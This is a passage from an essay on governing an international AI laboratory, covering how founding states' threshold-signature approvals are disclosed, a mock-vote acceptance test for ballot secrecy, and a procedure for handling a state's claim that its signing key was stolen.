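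The position of the Canadian think tank CIGI is less clear. A published summary of the paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues mentions measures against leaks but not votes. The summary is only a few paragraphs long, so the paper may contain more.

According to Libnanews, the European Future AI Initiative's laboratory will choose its own projects, and an advisory committee will help select its leaders. Neither that article nor the announcement in Telecompaper describes a vote by the member states or a rule for disclosing one. The call for a United Nations body in September 2026 doesn't create an institution, so there are no votes to disclose. Hindustan Times reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

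Earlier research also gave the subject little attention. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Its list of open design questions includes whether to decide by consensus or simple majority, but not whether votes should be public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that discusses governing AI training through blockchains, calls the conflict between transparency and privacy an open problem.

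### An acceptance test

Before the founders rely on a system, they should check that it reveals and hides what the treaty requires. They can test this with mock votes that use the same devices, network and staff as real votes. The mock votes need separate test keys that the chips reject, because an approval made with real keys would authorize the action.

The method can follow the cryptographers' test of ballot secrecy. For each mock motion, an organiser writes two lists of six approving founders, and a coin flip decides which list the devices follow. Four teams then try to name the list, each with the information that its role would have in practice:

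- The outsider has the published approvals, the laboratory's announcements and recordings of network traffic.
- The member has its own device and every message it received. Its own vote must be the same on both lists, or it would know the answer.
- The combiner has its disks and memory. In a secret ballot, this team plays the trustees, with one fewer than they need to open a ballot.
- The tracer has shares of the tracing key, first with a valid order to open the vote and then with one share too few.

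| Team | Open | Members only | Traceable on cause | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Names all six | Can only guess | Can only guess | Can only guess |
| Member | Names all six | Names all six | Can only guess | Can only guess |
| Combiner | Names all six | Names all six | Names all six | Can only guess |
| Tracer with a valid order | No tracer | No tracer | Names all six, with a proof | No tracer |
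| Tracer with too few shares | No tracer | No tracer | Can only guess | No tracer |

A vote with delayed disclosure should give the results for "traceable on cause" before the publication date and those for "open" afterwards.

A team that can only guess will be right about half the time. Over 100 motions, it would guess 63 or more correctly less than 1% of the time, so the founders could treat a score of 63 or more as a failure. But a leak that exposed one vote in five would raise the average score only to 60 and would usually go undetected. With 1,000 motions, which automated devices could run over a weekend, the threshold would be 541, and the same leak would produce a score of about 600.

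Where the table has a team naming all six, a single miss is also a failure, because the record is incomplete. The combiner is expected to succeed under "traceable on cause", and the founders should see this demonstrated before they sign the treaty. The member is the most likely to do better than it should, since some Schnorr-based protocols show signers one another's messages.

The organiser should repeat the test with a device unplugged, a wrong partial signature and a seventh approval that arrives late, because systems often leak when they handle errors. Another team should receive six founders' test secrets and try to produce an approval that names a seventh founder. This attempt should fail with an accountable signature or TAPS and succeed with ordinary Shamir shares.

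### When a state says its share was stolen

Suppose the thirty-day run ends in an accident and the auditors trace the approval to six states, including Canada. Canada says that someone stole its signing key. The treaty needs a procedure for such claims.

1. Canada files its claim within, say, fourteen days. The laboratory immediately stops accepting Canada's key and suspends any pending approval that depends on it.
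2. A panel checks the signature and the auditors' proof that they decrypted it correctly. If either check fails, Canada is cleared, and the panel investigates the auditors.
3. If both checks succeed, somebody used Canada's key. The panel compares the claim with the log of Canada's device.
4. The panel decides whether Canada approved the run, and who has to pay for the damage.

The log is useful only if Canada couldn't have rewritten it after the accident. Each founder should therefore publish a hash every month, computed from its log and a secret random number. The hash reveals nothing about the votes, but it commits the founder to that version of the log. In a dispute, Canada gives the panel the log and the random number, and the panel checks that they produce the published hash. The panel will also see Canada's other votes for that month and must keep them confidential.

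If the log lists the run, Canada's device signed the motion. A delegate who ignored instructions is more likely to have used it than an intruder, and that wouldn't excuse Canada. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treat what officials do in their official capacity as acts of the state, even if they disobey orders.

If the log doesn't list the run, someone probably signed with a copy of the key. That person could have been a thief, but Canada could also have copied its own key to deny the vote later. A government that planned this far ahead could have prepared a false log too. No technical evidence can reliably distinguish these cases, so the treaty has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The state that claims theft should bear it, since that state chose the guards and the device.

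The panel's decision can also invalidate the motion. If the record names exactly six founders and the panel rejects one, the motion never had enough approvals, and the laboratory must stop any work that still depends on it. An accountable multisignature that lists seven would still have enough approvals without one of them. Nothing can reverse a weight release, so a successful claim over one would change only the record and the liability.

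If several founders claim that their keys were stolen and used for the same approval, the laboratory should suspend every key and hold a new key ceremony before it accepts another motion. Either someone has broken into several governments' devices or some of the governments are lying, and the laboratory can't safely continue in either case.

Even when the panel accepts that a thief signed, the state should pay its share of the damage, because it was responsible for guarding the key. Having to pay either way would also remove the financial reason to falsely claim a theft, though not the political one. The ruling would still clear the state's government of having voted for the run, which is what its parliament needs to know.
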